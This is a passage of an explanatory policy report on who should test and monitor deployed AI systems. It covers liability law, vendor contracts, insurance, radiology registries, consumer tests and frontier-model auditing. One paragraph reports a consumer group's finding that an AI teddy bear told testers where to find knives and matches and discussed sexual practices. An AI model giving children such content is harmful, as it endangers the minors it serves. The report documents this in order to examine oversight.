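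The rules on evidence help outsiders who can't see inside the system. If the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

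All this puts more pressure on providers than on deployers. A provider can't use a contract to escape its liability to the patient, and it remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce. Even if the hospital also made a mistake, the provider owes the patient full compensation, although it can try to recover some of it from the hospital. A second directive would have made it easier to sue deployers, but Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned it in early 2025. Claims against hospitals still depend on national law, which often requires the patient to prove negligence.

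The directive will give providers more reason to test their systems and to ask hospitals for data. Providers may also write stricter conditions on use, so that they can blame a hospital that ignores those conditions. Hospitals would then have more conditions to check, but the directive itself gives them little new reason to measure a program's accuracy.

### What AI contracts promise

Deployers and providers also divide losses by contract. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI suppliers' contracts with those for online software in general, using data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

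| Term in the contract | AI suppliers | Online software in general |
|---|---|---|
| Limits how much the supplier has to pay | 88% | 81% |
| Limits how much the customer has to pay | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Covers other people's intellectual property claims against the customer | 33% | Not given |

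Mack doesn't say how many contracts the figures cover, so small differences may not be meaningful. But the gap in documentation promises is large, and it matters most for checking. If a travel agency finds that its chatbot makes more mistakes than the documentation says, it usually has no contractual promise to enforce. It can complain or leave, but it may not get its money back, which makes the check less useful. Consumers face similar terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* found that terms of service often give users rights to an AI system's output but disclaim any guarantee of it.

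A liability cap also leaves most of a large loss with the deployer. The National Law Review notes that caps usually depend on what the customer pays. If the small company pays $6,000 a year for its hiring program and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most 3% of a $200,000 loss from the provider. The cap gives the company more reason to test the program and gives the provider less reason to do so.

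An indemnity, a promise to cover other people's claims against the customer, has the opposite effect. Suppose the small company would otherwise have to compensate its applicants in full, so that the test is worth $5,000 to it. If the provider agrees to cover all of their claims, the test is worth only $500 to the company again and it stops testing. But a provider that makes the same promise to all 400 customers would gain up to $1.8 million from one test of the shared version. Moving the incentive to the provider works well if the fault is in that version, but badly if the fault depends on how each customer uses the program, because the provider can't see it and the customer no longer has much reason to look.

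Most indemnities seem to be narrower. *AI and Data Licensing*, a lawyer's account on Terms.Law, describes three common versions in 2026. Some cover only intellectual property claims, some add limited cover for the AI's false statements, and some cover all claims arising from its output. The broader ones restrict how customers use the system and may require specific safeguards. A customer with broader cover has less reason to test the system's accuracy but more reason to check that its own staff follow these rules, because it could lose the cover if they don't.

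Large customers can negotiate. The National Law Review suggests that if a provider refuses to cover biased or inaccurate output, the customer might use the refusal to get the provider to agree to detect errors or have a person review results. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends that customers also ask for audit rights, test information and notice of changes to the model. Mack gives no figure for how many AI contracts include audit rights. A hospital group could have its own analysts do an audit, but a travel agency that accepts standard terms online is unlikely to have audit rights or staff who could use them.

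A contract also can't remove a deployer's legal duties. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* points out that the parties can divide tasks and costs, but the Act determines which of them is the deployer.

### When a check creates evidence

Liability may discourage a deployer from testing its system, because a bad result could become evidence against it. As with New York's bias audits, a rejected job applicant could use the result in court, and her case is stronger if the company saw it and kept using the system.

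Not knowing about a fault is a weak defence if a court thinks the company should have tested for it. A company that finds a fault and fixes it is usually better off than one that never looked. Finding a fault is riskiest for a deployer that can neither fix the model nor easily stop using it. A small company may well be in that position, because only the provider can change the model.

A company can avoid the problem by having lawyers run the test. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a judge refused to make Workday give its bias-testing data to the applicants. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results.

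This ruling makes testing safer for companies that can afford lawyers, but it also gives them a reason to keep the results secret from other customers of the same software.

### A model of double-checking

In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) use a formal model to ask who should pay when a user follows an AI system's bad advice. In the model, the user can check the advice, and the provider can spend money to make the system more accurate.

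Suppose a doctor is considering a treatment that is worth 4 to him but has a 30% chance of harming the patient. If it does, the patient loses 20 and the doctor loses 4 in reputation. If the doctor has to compensate the patient, he wouldn't go ahead without AI, because his expected loss of 7.2 (30% × 24) is larger than his gain of 4.

An AI system now recommends the treatment. Its advice is correct if the system is reliable in this case, and no better than a coin toss if it is hallucinating. The doctor can check the advice, which lowers his payoff by 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. If he finds one, he ignores the advice and decides with only the information he had before.

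These numbers come from one of the paper's examples. Putting them into its formulas shows how often the AI would have to be reliable for the doctor to check its recommendation.

| Who pays for the patient's harm | When the doctor checks |
|---|---|
| The doctor | When the AI is reliable 14% to 89% of the time |
| The doctor pays 60%, the provider 40% | 6% to 61% of the time |
| Each pays half | Never |
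| The provider | Never |
| The doctor, unless he can show that he checked | Up to 95% of the time |

If the doctor bears all the costs, he ignores a very unreliable system, checks a mediocre one and trusts a very good one without checking. At 89% reliability, the advice is right about 95% of the time, because half of the hallucinations happen to be correct. If a check costs 1 instead of 0.2, he checks only when the AI is reliable between 28% and 53% of the time. If a check costs more than about 1.4, he never checks.

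When the provider pays for all of the harm, the doctor follows every favourable recommendation without checking. But concern for his reputation can still lead him to check. If harming a patient reduced his reputation by 20 instead of 4, he would check a system that is reliable 10% to 83% of the time, even though the provider still pays. An indemnity should therefore reduce checking less among doctors and lawyers than among companies whose customers never learn about the mistake.

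The last row of the table looks like the best way to get people to check, but a doctor who only has to prove that he checked, and not what he found, gives the treatment even when he discovers a hallucination. He does so because the check has already moved the cost to the provider, and his reputation isn't valuable enough to stop him. De Chiara and colleagues note that proving what he found may be difficult or expensive. A law that excuses deployers from liability because they have a monitoring policy could similarly encourage them to keep using a system after they find a problem.

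Making the doctor pay also has a drawback. In the model, users can't see how much the provider has invested in accuracy, so the provider can't charge more for a better system and invests only if it has to pay for harm. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the user liable can be better only if it leads the user to check. Once the basic technology is good enough, they favour making the provider liable, because checking adds little and the provider will improve the system further.

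For less risky activities (in this example, those with a chance of harm below about 17%), the doctor follows a favourable recommendation without checking it, regardless of whether he or the provider is liable. A lot of everyday chatbot use is also low-risk, so changes in liability are unlikely to make home users check more.

In the model, the doctor judges the system's average reliability correctly and can pay for any harm. A small deployer may misjudge the reliability and be unable to pay. If the small company with the hiring program has only $50,000, it can't lose more than that, so the $3,000 test is worth at most $1,250 to it, even if the law makes it fully liable.

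### Insurers as checkers

A company that can't pay a large claim can still pay a yearly insurance premium, and if the premium depends on how carefully the company uses AI, it has a reason to be careful. The insurer can also refuse to cover an untested system, require the deployer to keep logs or have a person review decisions, and make the deployer pay part of each loss. If the insurer can reject a claim because the deployer ignored these requirements, the deployer has a reason to check that it meets them.

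An insurer that covers applicants' claims at all 400 companies would gain as much from a shared test as a provider that had promised to pay those claims. But one fault in the shared program could produce 400 claims of $180,000 at the same time, or $72 million. Car insurers mostly don't face this problem because car accidents happen largely independently.

This is one reason why some insurers want to avoid AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses make these claims easy to exclude, but we can't infer from them how many insurers do so. An exclusion leaves the loss with the deployer. That should make deployers check more if they know about the exclusion, but a shop owner who hasn't read her policy may wrongly think it covers her chatbot.

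Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. PYMNTS describes one that the Canadian company Armilla launched with insurers at Lloyd's of London in May 2025. The Financial Times reported that it could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. An insurer has to establish the system's accuracy before selling such a policy, and somebody has to measure it again before the insurer pays. The policy therefore creates a clear safety condition and a reason to check it.

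Whether insurance reduces harm overall is less certain, because people with insurance have less reason to be careful. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that it does so only under two conditions. First, companies must already be too careless, for example because they couldn't pay for the damage they could cause or because they are overconfident about rare disasters. Second, the insurer must do enough to outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a financial interest in the idea, but he also collects many cases in which regulation by insurance failed.

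There is good evidence that insurers can reduce some risks. In one US study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer once monitoring started. Studies of rare but serious pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, have found that insurance reduced harm. The benefit was weak at best for frequent, minor pollution, and one study found that insurance increased the harm.

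Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research finding that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them to avoid lawsuits rather than to make their workplaces fairer. Some cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better where liability is clear and strict, because disputing fault then saves less money. The law on AI hiring programs is far from settled.

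Insurers also check large business customers much more carefully than consumers and small companies, because each inspection costs money. People in the industry told Trout that policies covering more than about $100 million get especially close attention. An insurer that charges a travel agency $1,000 a year would lose money if it spent $3,000 testing the agency's chatbot. It might pay for one test of a chatbot that hundreds of its customers use, but it will probably ask each agency to fill in a form about how it uses the chatbot. A hospital group is more likely to have to show the insurer its test results.

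Trout thinks insurance has the most potential when it covers the largest AI developers against catastrophes. He proposes that governments require this insurance and encourage a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own together. He doesn't expect such an insurer to emerge without government action. The proposal would mainly make providers safer and do little to help a small employer find out whether its hiring program treats applicants fairly.

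So far, the evidence that insurers can make people more careful comes from car and pollution insurance. AI-specific policies are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent harm. A convincing test would compare similar deployers with and without such a policy, and count failures instead of claims, since a company that hides its mistakes also makes fewer claims.

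## Who could check on behalf of many, and who would pay them

Like insurers, professional societies, auditors, public agencies, consumer groups and unions can check a system once and share the result with thousands of deployers and users. Each deployer then saves the cost of its own check but has to judge whether the checker is competent and honest, which is hard for a travel agency that couldn't have tested its chatbot itself.

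Even a fairly bad checker can be worth paying. In the earlier example, each of 400 companies would gain $500 from a reliable test of their hiring program, and a shared test would cost each of them $7.50. If the checker withheld half of the faults it found, the test would still be worth $250 to each company. The danger is that a company with good reason to run its own test will rely on the checker instead. The large employer in that example gets $50,000 of value from its own $3,000 test. If it relied on a checker that reported only a fifth of the faults the employer's test would find, it would save $3,000 but lose $40,000 in value.

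### A registry for radiology software

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional society, runs a registry called Assess-AI that monitors image-reading programs after hospitals start using them. ACR (2026) lists a dozen tasks the registry covers, including finding bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and broken bones in the neck.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that flags brain scans with signs of bleeding. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, monitoring works like this:

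- Software at the hospital collects details of each scan, the program's answer, the patient's demographic data and the text of the radiologist's report. The hospital removes anything that identifies the patient, apart from the date of the scan, and sends the rest to the registry.
- A large language model reads the report and answers whether the radiologist found bleeding.
- The registry compares this with the program's answer and calculates how often the two agree, which ACR calls the concordance rate.
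- The hospital gets its own rate and the national rate. If the two differ, its staff can look up the scans on which the program and the radiologist disagreed.

Organisations can't see each other's rates (Stjepanovic, 2025, *Assess-AI Report User Guide*). This privacy probably makes hospitals more willing to join, but it also prevents a hospital choosing between two programs from looking up how each performs at a similar hospital nearby.

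Prices start at $1,500 for an organisation with at most five radiologists and five imaging locations, and rise to $12,500 for one with more than 55 of each. Organisations new to ACR's registries also pay a one-time fee of $500. The main fee is probably yearly, since ACR's *Interest Form* offers the first year free to organisations that join its recognition programme for good AI practice. A small practice with one location would pay $1,500 per location, while a chain with 100 locations would pay $125 per location.

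A high concordance rate doesn't prove that a program is accurate. ACR calls the findings it extracts from reports "surrogate ground truth", because a language model inferred them and no radiologist labelled the scans for the purpose. The original report can also be wrong. Suppose the program is right about 90% of scans, radiologists are right about 95%, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 86% of scans (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05). If busy radiologists start copying the program's answer on half of the scans, the agreement rate on the hospital's dashboard will rise to 93%, but the accuracy of their reports will fall from 95% to 92.5%.

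*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a service that tracked this kind of agreement at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in Britain. The service analysed chest X-rays within each trust, so the trusts didn't have to pool their patients' data. Over three months, agreement between people and the AI stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers used past X-rays to simulate deployment, so the study mainly shows that such monitoring is feasible. In live use, a rise could mean that the software had improved or that doctors had begun to defer to it, and somebody at the hospital would have to find out which.

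Comparing hospitals also can't reveal a fault they all share. If an update makes the program miss small bleeds everywhere, each hospital's rate falls along with the national rate, so each hospital still looks normal. ACR could notice the national drop and warn everyone, which no single hospital could do.

It is unclear whether the registry has caught such a fault. ACR's announcement doesn't give the number of participating sites or an example of a problem the registry found. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, describe how a hospital could trace a drop in concordance to a scanner's software update, but they offer this as an illustration. They also point out that thousands of imaging facilities already send data to ACR's other registries, which means many could join this one without installing much new software. Coombs and Nierengarten work for ACR.

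### What happened to the assurance laboratories

A registry monitors programs that hospitals already use, but the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit with thousands of members, wanted independent laboratories to test programs before hospitals bought them. It proposed this in late 2023 and later talked of about 30 laboratories, spread across the US to reflect the country's mix of patients.

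CHAI gave up the plan in early 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. In October 2024, about 80 people from its member organisations were still discussing who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay for the tests and how poorer hospitals would get the results. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, now says hospitals proved more interested in monitoring programs after deployment than in testing them before purchase. He recalled that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which he didn't name, was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

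That anecdote supports the case for sharing the work, since few hospitals could spend so much. But a shared service needs funding before it has results to sell. CHAI instead began recommending companies that help hospitals manage their AI programs. One of them, BeeKeeper AI, came close to the original idea by using patient data from two medical schools to test heart failure models from different suppliers.

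The plan also met political opposition. In October 2025 two senior US health officials, Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, wrote that they wouldn't make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories, and called CHAI an unethical syndicate. They objected to its ties to the previous administration and to the idea of a private group acting as a regulator. Startups' investors had already criticized CHAI for having large technology companies as members, because they feared that incumbents would control which products reached the market.

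Several organisations have since offered certificates instead of laboratory tests. The Joint Commission (2026) certifies that a hospital has the governance, safeguards, monitoring and training to use AI responsibly, and states that it doesn't validate individual products. In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the certificate (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*). The certificate may reassure patients that somebody at the hospital is responsible for checking, but it doesn't help another hospital decide whether to buy the same sepsis program.

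### Public money and public results

The FDA, part of the department where O'Neill and Makary held office, is now paying for something close to a shared laboratory. ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that has tested medical devices for more than 60 years, announced in December that the FDA had hired it to track AI devices in hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals, publish the results in an online tool and test some of the devices itself. Small hospitals will be able to read the results without paying or contributing data.

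ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until the end of March 2027. Unless the hospitals provide data from before they joined, a full year's results are unlikely before 2028. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, and if ECRI tested 50 a year, it would need more than 32 years to test them all, so its choice of devices will matter a great deal. The programme also depends on one agency's budget and priorities, and CHAI's experience shows that official support can disappear quickly.

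Besides looking for problems itself, ECRI collects reports of them from others. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now covers AI and has begun to receive reports about it. A nurse who notices a strange alert may not know whether other hospitals have the same problem. ECRI could link her report to theirs and then use its laboratory to look for the fault.

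Consumer groups can test a product without the provider's help, as long as it is on sale. In November 2025 the American group PIRG published the results of long conversations with AI toys. Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual practices with them. FoloToy suspended sales, and OpenAI, whose model the bear used, cut off the company's access. FoloToy soon put the bear back on sale and said it had improved the safeguards.

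One conversation was enough to show that the toy was unsuitable for children. The testers also used the product as families would, with FoloToy's own instructions added to the model, so they could find a problem that a test of the model alone might have missed. But PIRG would need hundreds of decisions from a hiring program to show that it discriminates.

A union could collect that many decisions from its members. If a delivery company's software assigns shifts, one driver sees only her own, but a union with 500 members at the company can compare the shifts of older and younger drivers. The union also has a reason to act on the result and can raise it in negotiations. Rejected job applicants usually don't belong to a union at the company that rejected them, so somebody else has to check hiring programs for them.

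Public agencies can also invite outsiders to examine the systems they use. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tested a review process on a government agency's program for allocating housing assistance and a large company's program for tagging documents. The reviewer interviews people who built, run, use or are affected by a system, compares their answers and the test results with a list of good practices, and recommends improvements. In both cases, the reviewer found problems specific to the system.

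Kim and colleagues distinguish this from an audit, which looks mainly at a system's results after deployment. Their approach also covers how an organisation designed the system and makes decisions about it. This could help a family that the housing program wrongly ranks low, because the fault might lie in what the agency set the program to predict. However, the people who designed the process also ran both trials, and they describe their evidence as early. Interviewing everyone involved takes a lot of work, so a review like this suits one important public system better than each of a hospital's 30 programs.

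### Auditors with access to the provider

PIRG, ECRI and ACR can't see how a company trained its model or what its unpublished tests showed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting independent auditors see both at the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The auditors would verify the companies' claims about safety and security and evaluate the companies' practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice. They could interview staff and examine the models' internals, records of decisions and the allocation of computing power.

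The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. It also covers systems that a company uses only internally. Deployers and users could not check those systems, but could be affected if one failed.

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much an audit proves. At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and its conclusions are mostly limited to one particular system. The best current audits are at this level. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier companies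 and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones.

Even an audit that meets the proposal's near-term goal could miss deliberate deception, so a deployer can't take "independently audited" as proof that the provider hid nothing. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from wider auditing, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

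The audits would apply to few of the systems in the earlier examples. The proposal defines a frontier system as a general-purpose one that is at most a year behind the best. A travel agency's chatbot might use such a model, but a sepsis score or a conventional hiring program wouldn't count. And even a perfect audit of the chatbot's model couldn't show whether the agency had given it the right refund policy.

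The table compares the main designs.

| Checker | Who pays | What it can see | Whom it answers to | What downstream parties receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR's registry | Participating hospitals and practices | AI results and radiologists' reports | A professional society | Each participant's own rate and the national rate |
| ECRI's programme | The FDA | Data from participating hospitals, and devices in its laboratory | The FDA | A public monitoring tool and test reports |
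| Frontier auditor, as proposed | Usually the provider, unless others fund it | The provider's systems, records and staff | An accreditation body, if somebody sets one up | A summary or redacted report |
| Consumer group | Donors and members | The product as sold | Its supporters | A public report |
| Union | Its members | Members' experiences and records | Its members | Advice and negotiation |

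### When the audited company pays

The auditor with the best access is also the one most likely to depend on the provider for its income. If its report is too critical, the provider can hire another auditor next year. The auditor can please the provider without lying, by testing the easier cases, accepting the provider's explanation of a bad result or agreeing to a narrow scope.

CHAI's partner programme had a mild form of this problem. As CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers* described it in 2025, a company testing a model had to make sure that its performance report met parameters approved by the model's developer, and publishing the results was optional. Agreeing on the measure in advance can prevent disputes, but this arrangement gives the developer two ways to avoid embarrassment. It can approve a measure that favours its model, or it can keep the result private, as some New York employers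 did with bias audits they had paid for.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test another arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 factories into two groups at random. Factories in one group continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed several rules together:

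- Each factory got a randomly chosen auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Suppose there were 100 factories and every reported violation was real. The auditors would have cleared 93, of which 52 broke the limit. Learning that a factory had passed its audit would therefore reduce the chance that it was breaking the limit only from 59% to 56%.

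The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories in that group then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones. So the earlier false reports came largely from the auditors' incentives, and replacing dishonest firms with honest ones would probably have done less than changing who paid the auditors.

Since the researchers changed the rules as a package, the trial can't show how much central payment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Repeated checks may also be harder to copy for AI. Two auditors of a chatbot may disagree about what counts as dangerous advice, whereas two technicians measuring the same chimney can compare the result with a legal limit. The provider may also have updated the model before the second auditor arrives. Central payment would still remove the auditor's fear of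 losing a client, but a repeat audit can expose a false report only if the first auditor recorded the model version, the test cases and the standard it applied.

### What a working audit market needs

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards, modelled on the PCAOB, the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, make people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and standardise contracts so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient auditor.

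A board like this could keep auditors honest by repeating enough of their audits. Suppose an auditor has n equally valuable clients and will lose one of them if it reports a fault. If the board repeats a share f of all audits, always detects a false report in those it repeats, and then withdraws the auditor's accreditation, an auditor that hides a fault loses f × n clients on average. Reporting the fault is better for the auditor if f × n is greater than 1, so the board has to repeat more than 1 in n audits. That is more than 2% of audits for an auditor with 50 clients and more than 20% for one with five.

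Frontier AI auditors would be closer to the second case, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Each client would therefore provide a large part of an auditor's income. Either a board for frontier auditors would have to repeat many more audits than a board for auditors of hiring programs, or somebody other than the client would have to pay the auditors. Providers could contribute to a central fund that chose and paid the auditors, as in Gujarat. The companies that create the risk would still bear the cost, but they could no longer dismiss an auditor for being too strict.

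California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, given the public a way to report their misconduct, and barred them for a year from taking jobs with companies they had audited. These rules would have made misconduct riskier for auditors, but clients would still have paid the auditors' fees.

SB 813, in its spring 2025 version, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That would give them a strong reason to get their models certified, but an equally strong one to look for the most lenient certifier. The defence would also weaken the pressure from liability, so a bad certifier could leave users worse off than no certifier. Neither bill would have settled whether a certified model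 suited a particular deployer's customers.

Honest auditors also need customers who care about what they find. CHAI's laboratories failed partly because nobody had established who those customers were. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. They also suggest that governments clarify which AI risks insurance covers, which would give insurers a reason to ask for audits. A government department or large hospital group can refuse to buy an unaudited system. A travel agency can't make a large provider get audited, but it would benefit if the provider did so to satisfy bigger customers.

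### Who should do which checks

Some people think, with good reason, that providers and auditors with inside access should do the checking. Only someone with that access can examine the safeguards and unpublished test results, and only the provider can fix the model for everybody. Brundage and colleagues add that publishing more information can't replace auditors, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It would also be wasteful for 400 companies to look for the same fault.

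Radiologists who work with AI tend to emphasise the need for each hospital to do its own checks. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* argues that hospitals should test the programs they buy on their own patients, adjust the alert level if necessary and keep monitoring. Coombs and colleagues also warn that a program authorised by the FDA may not perform equally well everywhere, and that hospitals remain responsible for validating it.

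One reason is that the share of patients who have a disease varies between hospitals. Suppose a program catches 90% of brain bleeds and correctly clears 90% of the scans without one. If 30% of the scans in the provider's study showed a bleed, 79% of the program's alerts in that study were correct. At a hospital where 5% of scans show a bleed, the same program would be right in only 32% of its alerts, and radiologists may start to ignore them. An auditor at the provider's office could confirm both 90% figures without learning about this problem.

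However, a small hospital has too few cases to measure precisely what share of bleeds the program catches. If it scans 500 heads a year and 5% show a bleed, it has only 25 cases to test. If the program finds 22 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. The hospital needs a large outside study to estimate that rate, and its own records to find out how common bleeds are among its patients. Combining the two gives a much better forecast of false alarms than either one alone.

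So whether checking belongs upstream or downstream depends on whether the safety condition holds equally for every deployer or varies with local patients, staff or instructions. The brain-scan program could have this division of work:

| Question | Who should answer it | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does this version catch as many bleeds as the provider claims? | An independent laboratory | Confirm that it runs the same version |
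| Does it work worse with some scanners or patients? | A registry that collects data from many hospitals | Send its data and look at its own disagreements |
| Do staff use it only on suitable scans? | The hospital | Review a list of scans |
| Do radiologists notice its mistakes? | The hospital | Have them read some scans with known answers |
| Should hospitals everywhere stop using it? | The provider or the regulator | Report serious problems and stop using it locally |

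The fourth question is easy to neglect. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, doubts that a doctor's brief glance at an X-ray offers much protection, and Health Data Management adds that a hospital needs to audit whether such reviews catch serious errors. No outside body can audit the reviews from the program's results alone. The hospital also has to decide in advance who may override the program in an emergency, who may suspend it across a department, and who decides that it is safe to use again.

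A fund financed by providers could pay the laboratory, since its result concerns the providers' claims and helps all their customers. Hospitals could share the cost of the registry, with a lower price or a public subsidy for the small independent hospitals that test least. Each hospital would pay to review its own use of the AI system.

Outside checks would cover the model underlying the travel agency's chatbot, and the agency would compare some of the chatbot's answers with its refund policy. A person using a chatbot at home has little left to check beyond whether an answer makes sense in her situation. A rejected job applicant can do even less, so a regulator, or a body it pays, has to collect employers' data for her.

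Under this division of work, the outside checker must also tell deployers when its findings stop applying. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state its assumptions, and want its conclusions to expire automatically if those assumptions no longer hold. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If the provider updates the brain-scan program on Monday, the hospital should learn that day that the laboratory tested an older version, and someone at the hospital must have the authority to suspend the program until new results arrive.
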